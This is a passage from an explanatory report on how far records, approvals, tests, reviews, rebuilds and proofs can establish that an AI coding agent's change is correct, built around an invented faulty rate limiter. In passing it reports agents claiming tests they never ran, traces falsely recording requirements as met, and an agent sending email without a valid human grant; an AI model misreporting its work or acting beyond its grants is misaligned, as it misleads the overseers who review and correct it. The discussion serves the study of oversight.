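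The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each type of summary was used with different tasks, so the comparison is rough. The participants' explanations are more informative, and several who accepted a wrong answer wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. The process in the rate limiter's session log would probably look reasonable too, since the agent read the server code, made a tidy change and ran a test.

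For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant step. Every participant judged four answers with the interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong.

| Result | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

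The counts are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report. The new interface made people more confident when they were wrong but did not reduce the number of wrong answers they accepted. Twelve people are too few to rule out a real gain in accuracy, and the confidence interval for the increase in misplaced confidence barely excludes zero.

One likely cause is that the interface took its information from the agent's trace. If the trace wrongly recorded that the agent had met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick beside that requirement. A signed log would preserve the same error. Many participants redid the task themselves in a browser, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy between the two interfaces. Several said they would not make that effort in everyday life.

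The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistaken suggestions when doing so took extra work. A reviewer can approve the rate limiter with one click, but would have to find the deployment file or start four servers to disprove its report.

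### What rules accept as proof

Rules have to specify evidence that someone can check, and the existence of a record is much easier to check than the quality of the work. For example, Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of ...". Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limitations and stay aware of automation bias.

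Neither duty applies yet, because an amending law postponed both. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and critical infrastructure, it moved the date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). For AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). Whether an agent counts as high-risk depends on its use, and one that maintains a shop's orders service probably would not.

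Zhao and colleagues point out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who must write them, so a log kept entirely by the harness might satisfy it. Article 14 requires more because it concerns what people are able to understand, and a log of people clicking "confirm" is no evidence of that.

After the SolarWinds attack, the US government required federal agencies to obtain a signed form from software producers before using certain products. Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) describes this "Common Form" as one in which producers attested to their own development practices. A company that didn't know its build server was compromised could have signed it in good faith.

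On 23 January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew the requirement. Its memorandum, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), makes each agency's head ultimately responsible for the security of the software and hardware on its network. Agencies now set their own requirements. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes OMB's complaint that the old process "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". This is one administration's judgement of its predecessor's policy and doesn't establish that the forms failed to improve security. Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* notes that OMB also objected that the form had diverted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own software.

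Automatic gates can require even less than a form does. GitHub treats a skipped check as passed, which could let the rate limiter through a gate that seems designed to stop it. Suppose the shop adds a required test that starts four server processes and counts the accepted requests. To save time, someone sets the test to run only when a change touches the deployment file. The agent's change touches only the server code, so GitHub skips the test and allows the merge. A manager could later read, correctly, that the change satisfied every required check, even though the test that counts requests never ran.

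### A confirmation and an approval

Many rules for agents require a person's approval, so it matters what counts as approval. Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. They first turn this into a claim an auditor could test. Each external email with an attachment must fall within a grant, a permission issued by an authorization server. The grant must name the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve the grant before the agent sends the email.

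On 6 March the agent emails a document to a press address. Its log contains a confirmation from its chat interface under a user's name. The auditor compares this log with those of the authorization server and the gateway that every external email passes through.

| Email | Agent's log | Authorization server's log | Mail gateway's log | Did it follow the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To outside counsel | Sent under a named grant | Matching grant, approved three seconds earlier | Matching delivery | Yes |
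| To the press | Sent after a confirmation in the chat | No grant | Matching delivery | No |
| A third email | Sent, with no grant named | Lost for that hour | Delivery | Cannot tell |
| A fourth email | No entry | No matching grant | Delivery from the agent's account | Cannot tell |

If the server's log is complete, the press email alone disproves the firm's claim. The confirmation doesn't change this, because the agent's own interface wrote the entry and no independent record shows that a person approved that recipient and attachment. Under a draft internet standard that Zhao and colleagues cite, such confirmations are also not enough on their own to authorise an action.

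The finding is narrower than it may sound. The user may well have wanted to send the document to the press, but the email would still have broken the policy. A valid grant for the third email may have existed but been lost when the firm moved its storage. For the fourth, someone else may have used the same account. An auditor who treated every missing record as a violation could accuse people of things that didn't happen.

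Coding agents create the same ambiguity when they ask "Shall I merge this?" in a chat window and the harness logs a "yes". As with the server's grant, the hosting platform's own record of an approval is much better evidence than the harness's log.

### What a genuine approval leaves unknown

Suppose that the rate limiter's reviewer signs in to the hosting platform and approves the exact commit. The record still doesn't show:

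- whether the account's owner approved the change, or someone else with access to the account did;
- which files the reviewer opened, and for how long;
- whether the reviewer compared the code with the ticket or only with the agent's report;
- whether the reviewer knew that the service runs as four processes;
- whether the reviewer meant "this is correct", "this looks harmless" or "I trust the author";
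- who bears legal responsibility if the change fails.

In the session evidence that Kainan and Hershman propose, the reviewer field holds a login or email address, which would not help answer any of these questions. Researchers face the same difficulty. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted every proposed change without comments as unreviewed because its data did not distinguish silent approval from no review.

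Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews in which seventeen developers described overseeing agents through spot checks and rules of thumb, without reading everything, though some approvals given without comment surely follow careful reading. Demanding more approvals may make this worse. Zhao and colleagues warn that asking a person to confirm every action separately may encourage automation bias, and suggest approving a defined batch of actions at once. For code, a team might have one person review a group of related changes carefully instead of clicking through twenty requests a day.

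### Auditing records in place of work

Accountants encountered this problem long before software teams did. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's systems of control rather than the work those systems are supposed to control. Organisations then learn to produce what auditors can check. An audit can meet its own standards and still show little about whether the hospital, school or company does its job well.

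An auditor reviewing the rate limiter could easily find a ticket, a signed session log, an approval from an authorised reviewer and valid build provenance, and record that the shop's controls had worked. The auditor would miss the fault because the audit would not check how many requests the service accepts.

The case for auditing controls is reasonable, because no auditor can test every change and a team that keeps good records may also write better code. A company can test this assumed link by taking a random sample of changes with complete records and another without them, testing the code in both, and comparing the numbers of faults. If the numbers are similar, complete records are not a useful sign of correctness at that company. The link could also weaken once teams know that auditors reward complete records, because these are usually easier to produce than correct code.

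### What attribution makes possible

Attribution has other uses that don't depend on mistaking it for proof of correctness. A company can use it to revoke a faulty agent's access as well as recall the agent's changes. A customer with a claim for damages needs to know which company supplied the code. Despite its weaknesses, the US form gave the government a named company to question if the company's statement proved false.

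Records also make investigations possible. In Zhao and colleagues' case, an auditor could show that the press email broke the policy only because the agent, the authorization server and the gateway kept separate logs. If only the agent's log had existed, the firm could have pointed to the confirmation and said that a person had approved the email.

Another argument is that people take more care when they must answer for a decision, but the evidence is mixed. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots on simulated flights in highly automated cockpits. Telling pilots that they would be accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often, but they may have been more careful to begin with. However, Wilkins lists a later experiment, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, among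 the studies in which accountability improved performance.

If the pilots are any guide, putting a reviewer's name in a log won't do much unless the reviewer also feels responsible for how the code behaves. A team might encourage this by asking whoever approved the rate limiter to help investigate when orders surge. The reviewer also needs enough time to review the next change, since even someone who feels responsible may not read changes properly with twenty approvals waiting.

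## What a passing test establishes

The signature on a test result can prove only that a given test suite passed on given code, so the result has every weakness of the suite. It still looks like better evidence than a reviewer's approval, because somebody ran the code. Agents sometimes report tests they never ran, but even a genuine result can miss a fault. Suppose a trustworthy server runs the rate limiter's test on the exact commit, the test passes, and the server signs a statement containing the digests of the code and the test. The statement is true, but the service still admits 400 requests a minute because the test did not catch this.

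*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that whether a pass indicates correctness depends on which behaviour the suite covers, whether its expected results are right, and the environment in which it runs. The rate limiter's test is weak because its environment has only one process.

The verdict "passed" also depends on other software. Wu and colleagues describe an old experiment in which a patched PHP interpreter helped determine whether its own tests passed. In a more recent audit, fixing the program that reads test logs changed the verdict on 79 patches.

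### Wrong patches that pass

Most measurements of this problem use SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real issues from 12 Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The benchmark runs tests that the agent has not seen, which come from the developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened to remove unclear issues and unfair tests. These are better testing conditions than most companies have, because the developers had a working fix when they wrote the tests.

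Two early studies produced percentages that look comparable but measure different things.

| | Aleithan and colleagues | Wang, Pradel and Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Passing patches examined | 251 from one agent, on all of SWE-bench | 877 from three later agents, on SWE-bench Verified |
| Method | People compared each patch with the developers' fix | A computer ran all the project's tests |
| Patches found wrong | 32 (12.75%) | 68 (7.8% on average) |

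*SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) puts another 37 patches in a separate category for incomplete fixes, so its figure of 12.75% of passing patches excludes them. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) ran the other test files as well, and 7.8% of passing patches failed, which is about 4.5% of all 500 tasks.

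The benchmark probably doesn't explain the difference, because Aleithan and colleagues also found 12.5% of their agent's passing patches incorrect on SWE-bench Verified. The studies used different agents and methods. A human reviewer can spot a fault that existing tests miss, but can also misjudge an unfamiliar fix.

By 2026 researchers were writing new tests to look for such faults. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used a model to strengthen the tests for SWE-bench Verified in two stages. The model first wrote tests for relevant lines that the existing tests did not reach. It then wrote plausible but wrong versions of each fix and added tests to reject any wrong versions that still passed.

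Yu and colleagues ran the stronger tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. In one task, the code had to give a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test tried only a text password, so it passed 25 patches that failed to convert other kinds of password to text. The researchers examined 100 rejected patches by hand and found that 47 had faulty logic and 35 were incomplete.

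Some of the new tests were too strict. Yu and colleagues found that the tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details specific to the developers' own fix, and corrected those tests before calculating the 19.78%. Excluding those 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or about 15%. The true share could also be higher, since the stronger tests will have missed some faults.

### Requirements that the tests leave out

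A patch can do what the issue asks and still be unacceptable to the project. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pydantic, a Python library for checking data. A contributor added a working way to leave certain fields out of saved data, then redesigned it after a reviewer objected that it changed a public format and would break other people's programs. A test of the new feature would pass with either design.

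He and colleagues collected requirements like this from real review comments and used them to build 303 repair tasks from 75 Python projects. Each task has one set of tests for the repair and another for the additional requirement, which they call a constraint. Four models received the issue and a written description of the constraint. Of the 644 patches that passed the repair tests, 221 (34.3%) broke the constraint. The share was 29.5% for GPT-5.5, the strongest model, and 53.6% for GPT-4o mini, the weakest.

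When the models were not given the constraint, about 49% of the patches that passed the repair tests violated it (calculated from the published rates). Stating a requirement therefore helps, but a separate test is still needed. Stating the constraint also seems to have made the repair harder, because fewer patches passed the repair tests when the models had it.

The 34.3% doesn't estimate how often agents break constraints in ordinary work, because He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural repair could pass the repair tests and still break the constraint. Many real changes don't carry this risk.

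For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that AI agents had written and that had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 pull requests that people had written and the projects had already merged. Nobody told them which ones came from AI.

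The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the agents' test scores on average. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass.

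However, many of the rejected patches may have been correct. The maintainers rejected some for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or did not fix the issue. The agents also had no chance to revise their work after a review, which human contributors normally get. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so current agents may do better. The study is evidence that a passing test doesn't replace review, but not that half of a company's passing agent changes are faulty.

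### Correct patches that fail

Tests can also reject code that fixes the reported problem. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a date form crashes when someone submits an enormous year. The benchmark's test requires the repaired form to return exactly "0-0-0", a value that appears nowhere in the issue. A patch that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

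Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, call such tests overspecified. They asked two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for them, and counted a task only if both models flagged it. On tasks already known to be overspecified or sound, the models together caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

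To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests and reran patches that had failed the original versions. The loosened tests still had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the developers' fix. But a looser test will let more patches through even if the original was fair, so they repeated the procedure on control tasks that neither model had flagged.

| Tasks | Claude's instructions | Failed patches | Share that passed the loosened tests |
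|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both models | Loosen unstated requirements, with the models' findings as a guide | 2,186 | 61% |
| Flagged by both models | The same, without the findings | 2,186 | 49% |
| Flagged by neither | Loosen one requirement, even though the tests are fine | 417 | 29% |
| Flagged by neither | Loosen unstated requirements, if there are any | 417 | 0% |

The 29% is a reason not to treat the 61% as the share of correct patches. Five control tasks accounted for 96 of the 120 patches that passed after forced loosening. In four of those tasks, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original test was right to reject them. Some of the 61% are probably wrong in the same way. The 0% is also less independent than it looks, because Claude had already judged those tasks sound.

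METR's maintainers found this problem far less often. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and would have accepted a patch for only one issue. The sample is small, and maintainers can reject a patch for its style as well as its behaviour. The result still suggests that the overall share of failed patches that should have passed is well below 61%, a figure that applies only to the flagged tasks.

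The two kinds of error shift benchmark scores in opposite directions. The stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered scores by an average of 14.56 points, while counting every patch that passed the loosened tests would raise them by up to 12. Even if these errors cancelled out and the average score was about right, wrong patches would still be among those that passed, so the score doesn't help a company decide whether to release a particular change.

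### Finding what a test suite misses

Several techniques can expose faults that ordinary tests miss. They are easiest to compare on a simplified rate limiter that runs in one process. If `count < 100`, the limiter accepts a request and adds one to the count, which resets to zero at the start of each minute. Suppose it has two tests, both of which pass. One checks that the limiter accepts a single request, and the other sends 150 requests within a minute and checks that it refuses the last.

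Mutation testing deliberately introduces errors into the code to check whether the tests catch them. A tool might change `count < 100` to `count <= 100`, so that the limiter accepts 101 requests, and run the tests again. Both tests still pass, so they can't be used to tell whether the limit is 100 or 101. A new test that checks that the limiter accepts request 100 and refuses request 101 would catch this change.

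In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) altered the developers' fixes in SWE-bench Verified in this way. In 77% of the tasks, at least one altered version passed every test. Their new tests lowered the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2% to 9.0%, less than the tests in *SWE-ABS* did, so the number of wrong patches that researchers find depends heavily on the tests they add. Yu and colleagues added tests in stages and counted the tasks in which the tests rejected a passing patch. Their initial model-written tests did so in 190 tasks. Adding tests for lines not yet reached raised this to 198, and adding tests based on wrong versions of the fix raised it to 251, so tests can evidently run a line without checking what it does.

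Property-based testing checks code against a general rule, using many generated inputs instead of hand-picked examples. For the limiter, the rule might be that no 60-second period contains more than 100 accepted requests. A tool that generates many arrival times might send 100 requests at 12:00:59 and another 100 at 12:01:00. The limiter would accept all 200, because its count resets between the two bursts. Neither of the original tests could reveal this, since each stays within a single minute. This is a fault if the developer meant the limit to apply to any 60 seconds, but not if they meant each minute on the clock. The ticket doesn't say which, so someone has to settle that before writing the rule.

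Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. The shop could replay a day's traffic through the new limiter and an older one it trusts. Suppose the results differ because only the new limiter counts health checks, the requests a load balancer sends to see whether a server is running. The comparison would reveal the difference even though no test mentions health checks. Someone would then have to decide which version is right.

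It can be hard to decide whether a patch that passes its tests is correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu used a model to write tests that would distinguish agents' passing patches from the developers' fixes, and found that 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from the fixes. Of the 77 differing patches they examined closely, they judged 22 wrong and four correct. They could not decide about the other 51, often a sign that the issue did not say what should happen.

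An agent can't see hidden tests while it works, so it can't fit its code to them. Suppose a colleague who knows from the deployment file how the shop runs its service writes a hidden test with four server processes, which the original rate limiter would fail. Mutation, property-based and differential testing would miss that fault if they ran only one process. The tools built by Li and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues concentrate on the functions or classes that a fix modifies, so they would not have changed the number of processes in the deployment file.

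Benchmarks also have to keep hidden tests and fixes from the agent. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that two benchmarks gave agents files that included later commits containing the fixes. When another group blocked such leaks in SWE-bench Pro and repaired some of its tasks, 186 of one model's passes became failures, while only 15 failures became passes. A copied fix may be correct, but it is poor evidence about the agent's next change, when there will be no fix to copy.

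### When the agent writes the tests

An agent that misunderstands a task can build the misunderstanding into both the code and the test, as the rate limiter's agent did. *TDD-Agent* (2026) reports the same pattern in a system that writes tests and code together and revises both. In most of the system's failures, the code passed the tests the system had written but failed the project's hidden tests. Further revision could not fix these faults because the system's own tests could not detect them.

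In an experiment that Wu and colleagues review, a model revised code to pass generated tests. The researchers ran hidden tests on the patches that passed, both before and after the revisions.

| Model | Stage | Passed the generated tests | Of those, failed the hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Before revision | 229 | 50 (21.8%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
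| GPT-4o | Before revision | 176 | 58 (33.0%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

For each model, revision added 22 patches that passed the generated tests, but only eight or nine more that also passed the hidden ones. Revision was worthwhile because it produced more good patches, but it also made passing the generated tests weaker evidence of correctness, since the model had used those tests to change the code. These models are old, and the effects may differ in size for current ones.

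Agents' tests can also be too weak to detect a completely broken program. In one example, *SWE Atlas* (2026) replaced the body of a function that processes incoming mail with an instruction to return zero. GPT-5.4's test passed on both versions because it used only messages that the program had already seen, for which zero is the right answer.

*Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) examined more than 1.2 million commits and found that agents were more likely than other authors to add mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real components. Mocks make tests faster, but they can replace the behavior the test needs to check. If the shop repaired its limiter by keeping the count in a shared database, a test with a mock database could pass even if the real processes never shared a count. Agents also write temporary tests that print values to show how a program behaves, according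 to *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026). A script that only prints values passes whenever it runs without crashing, so some of these tests may not check any results.

*SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest measurement of agents' tests. Agents wrote tests for 619 tasks, and the researchers ran them on 82,579 patches that the official tests had sorted into correct and incorrect. GPT-5.6 Sol's tests rejected 88.57% of the incorrect patches but accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. On 59.29% of the tasks, its tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the developers' fix, which is a common standard for a good test. Its tests classified every patch correctly on only 9.21% of the tasks. That standard is very demanding because each task had an average of 133 patches, and the researchers had also removed the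 easiest tasks.

These tests are still useful, because a pass is at least four times as likely for a correct patch as for an incorrect one, by the earlier probability calculation. However, the patches came from many models and harnesses, so the result doesn't show how well an agent's tests catch its own mistakes. They probably catch fewer of those, for the reason the rate limiter illustrates. *REAgent* (2026) reports that even imperfect tests can help agents repair code, although only 12.97% of the tests that models wrote without special guidance were correct. Tests can therefore be worth writing even when a pass isn't enough evidence to release the code.

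Many passing tests may be little better than one as evidence that a change is correct. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) found that the model Qwen3.6-27B ran an average of 18 more commands after its first passing test, many of them further tests. In one of the two harnesses, it then submitted the patch it already had in 80% to 87% of those runs. A signed log of such a session could contain a dozen passes on the same code, but the extra passes would add little evidence if the tests all missed the same errors.

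Provenance can help a reader decide how much weight to give a passing test. Wu and colleagues recommend recording where each test came from, when it was written, and whether the agent could see the test or its results while writing the code. The rate limiter's commit already contains part of this information, since it shows that the agent added the code and its only test in the same change.

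## Verifying the change itself

Besides testing a change, an organisation can have someone else rebuild the software, get a second opinion on the code, release the change gradually, or prove that the code has a particular property. These checks don't rely on the agent's account of its work, but each can miss some faults, and most could miss the one in the rate limiter.

### Independent rebuilding

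A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can produce a bit-for-bit identical package. Someone who doesn't control the original build service can then rebuild the package and compare digests. If an attacker has tampered with only one of the builds, the digests will differ. SLSA points out that the poisoned cache in the TanStack attack would not have spread to an independent rebuilder's machines, so a clean rebuild would not have matched the malicious packages.

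How often rebuilding works depends heavily on the software.

| Software | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Debian forky, for 64-bit PCs | Repeat Debian's own build | 97.2% reproduced |
| Debian forky, for 64-bit PCs | Build under varied conditions | 95.4% reproducible |
| Android apps that matched when F-Droid published them | Rebuild them later | 83% rebuilt, and 94% of those matched |
| Popular Python releases without compiled parts | Rebuild with Google's OSS Rebuild | 56.5% rebuilt, and 19.1% of those matched |

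Forky is the next release of the Linux distribution Debian. *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives the 97.2%, which comes from rebuilds that copy Debian's original build conditions as closely as possible. The 95.4% comes from Reproducible Builds, a project that deliberately varies the conditions to find what makes packages differ. Since May 2026, Debian has kept most new packages out of forky if they can't be reproduced, as well as packages that used to be reproducible but no longer are. Maintainers can ask for exceptions, according to a message from Debian (2026).

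The Android figures suggest that companies should rebuild soon after release. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of F-Droid, a catalogue of free apps. Researchers tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had once matched, and only about 78% could still be rebuilt and matched. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed rebuilds.

The Python figures come from *No Snake Oil* (Dietrich and White, 2026), which ran Google's tool on 10,449 releases. Most of the differences it found were in descriptive files, which may, for instance, name a different version of the build tool. A comparison that ignored such harmless differences accepted 78.9% of the rebuilds whose source matched the published package, or about 42% of all the releases. These figures don't measure the coverage of Google's own service, which signs SLSA provenance for packages it can reproduce and requires no work from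 their maintainers. Suozzo (2025) wrote in *Introducing OSS Rebuild* that the service covered "thousands of packages" at launch.

A rebuilder also has to find the right source, and even accurate provenance can lead it to the wrong one. Another tool in Dietrich and White's study took the commit for version 1.5.2 of the freezegun library from the package's attestation. The attestation recorded the commit that had started the release workflow, but the version number wasn't changed to 1.5.2 until a later commit, so the tool built version 1.5.1.

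Rebuilding can't find a fault that is already in the source. In a 2026 conference talk, Google's Matthew Suozzo said the compromised xz package was fully reproducible. The OSS Rebuild team now also watches builds for odd behaviour. During the xz build, for example, a program other than the compiler also wrote compiled code, and the build read test files even though the tests were switched off. Suozzo conceded that such signs are easier to see in hindsight. Building the rate limiter would produce no such signs, and every rebuilder would get the same faulty package.

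### Review by a second person or model

Reviewers can catch faults in the source code, and AI agents have recently become much better at this. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested review agents on 1,000 past changes from 98 open-source projects, each containing a bug that people had since confirmed and fixed. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9% of the bugs within its five highest-ranked comments, at an average cost of $2.97. Claude Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

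The original human reviewers had caught about half of these bugs, and people found the rest only after merging the change. Opus 5 caught 79.6% of the bugs the reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. This is good evidence that an agent can add to a human review. It doesn't show that agents review better than people, because the human detection rate of 50% reflects how the researchers selected the bugs.

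The agents did up to 25.5% worse on 800 changes from a large company's private repositories. There, 22.8% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. The rate limiter's fault isn't visible in the diff either. Misleading descriptions of changes also fooled some agents, and the rate limiter came with one.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found that the strongest systems detected only about a third of 584 known defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. The defects come from SWE-bench issues, so they all stayed in the code until someone reported them, which probably makes them harder to find than a mixed set of defects. That can't explain the whole gap, since Opus 5 found 64.2% of the bugs that reviewers had missed. Differences in the agents and the scoring may account for the rest.

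Detection rates also leave out false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that models can reject correct code and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. False alarms do more harm if the reviewer can rewrite the code, as Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* with 116 programming-contest problems. One model wrote a solution, and a reviewer, without running it, returned either the same program or a revised one.

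| Author | Passed without review | Passed after Claude Opus 4.7's review | Passed after GPT-5.5's review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs, it fixed 26 and broke 5, while GPT-5.5's review of Claude's programs fixed 3 and broke 13. These rates probably don't carry over to changes in large projects, but a weaker reviewer with permission to edit can evidently break more than it fixes. A team can reduce this risk by limiting the reviewer to comments or by rerunning the tests after every revision.

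Reviewers help most when they don't miss the same faults as the author. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, but notes that none of the papers it cites measured this directly in a process where one model writes, another reviews and nothing else checks the result.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer.

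An audit of one same-model run in Song's study found that 92% of the error descriptions appeared word for word in the script that saved the results. Song could not confirm that a model had written the descriptions, and excluded the run. The remaining same-model records also lack the raw output needed to check them.

Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, models guessing at random among those would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, so two leading models may be less independent than one would expect from their having different makers.

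For the rate limiter, the reviewer's knowledge matters more than the reviewer's model. An engineer who runs the orders service and knows it has four processes would probably ask immediately where the count is kept.

### Staged release

Some faults will get past every reviewer. A staged release limits the damage by giving a new version to a small share of users first. Engineers then watch how it behaves and withdraw it if something goes wrong.

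Suppose a shop handles 10,000 orders an hour, and a faulty change corrupts one order in 1,000. A full release would corrupt about ten orders an hour. If the shop first sends 5% of its orders to the new version, it would lose about one every two hours. But with fewer orders, the fault also takes longer to appear. The chance of at least one corrupted order among the first *n* is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 39% after an hour (500 orders) and 95% after six hours (3,000 orders). Somebody also has to notice the corrupted order.

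A staged release could hide the rate limiter's fault. If the shop first installs the new version on one of the four processes, that process admits at most 100 requests a minute, which matches the agent's test. The service's total doesn't expose the fault at this stage because the other three processes still have no limit. The fault becomes visible only when all four processes run the new code, traffic exceeds 100 requests a minute, and someone is monitoring the total.

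Withdrawing the change would then make matters worse, since the old version has no limit and the new one allows only 400 requests a minute. Rollback also can't undo some of what a faulty version has done, such as charging customers or shipping goods.

### Proof-carrying code

Tests and staged releases cover only some of the situations that code will meet, but a proof can cover all of them. *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), by the computer scientist George Necula, describes how to run a program safely without trusting its producer:

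1. The user publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of memory a program may read or change.
2. A tool computes a logical formula from the policy and the program. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
3. The producer finds a proof of the formula and sends it with the program.
4. The user computes the formula again from the program that arrived, and runs a small checker to confirm that the proof is valid.

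This works without a signature. If an attacker alters the program in transit, the formula may change too, and the user rejects the program if the proof no longer fits. If the proof still fits, the altered program also obeys the policy and is safe to run. The user has to trust the policy, the checker and the tool that computes the formula, but doesn't need to know who wrote the program. Finding a proof can take a lot of work, but checking one is mechanical.

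A proof about the faulty rate limiter would be short. Let *c* be the counter in one process, and assume that the process handles one request at a time. It accepts a request only if *c* < 100, and then adds one to *c*. The claim is that *c* never exceeds 100:

- At the start of each minute *c* = 0, so the claim holds.
- Suppose *c* ≤ 100 when a request arrives. If *c* < 100, the process accepts the request, and the new value, *c* + 1, is at most 100. If *c* = 100, the process refuses the request and *c* stays the same.

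Since *c* counts accepted requests, no process ever accepts more than 100 in a minute. The proof covers every possible sequence of requests, which no test could, and a checker would rightly accept it. But if the four processes accept a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ requests, the proof establishes only that each of these numbers is at most 100. It follows that

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ ≤ 400,

whereas the ticket required the sum to be at most 100. The proof is valid, but it proves the wrong property. Nobody could prove the right one for this code, and an attempt to do so would have exposed the fault. However, whoever stated the property would have had to know that the service runs as several processes.

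### Proofs written by people and by AI

*Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) describes two well-known examples of substantial programs that engineers have proved correct. The seL4 operating-system kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code and a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code requires. Enyedi considers such work too expensive for the vast majority of software.

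AI could do much of the human work of writing proofs, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. A model can fail a hundred times, and the checker will reject each invalid proof. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave models formal specifications and asked for code with a machine-checked proof. The models succeeded on 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. These results are more than a year old, so current models probably do better.

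The benchmark supplied the specifications, but in ordinary work someone has to write them. If the agent writes both the specification and the code, the same misunderstanding can affect both, as it can when the agent writes both code and tests. A person can check for this by reading the specification, which is often much shorter than the proof.

### Certificates of validity for agents' actions

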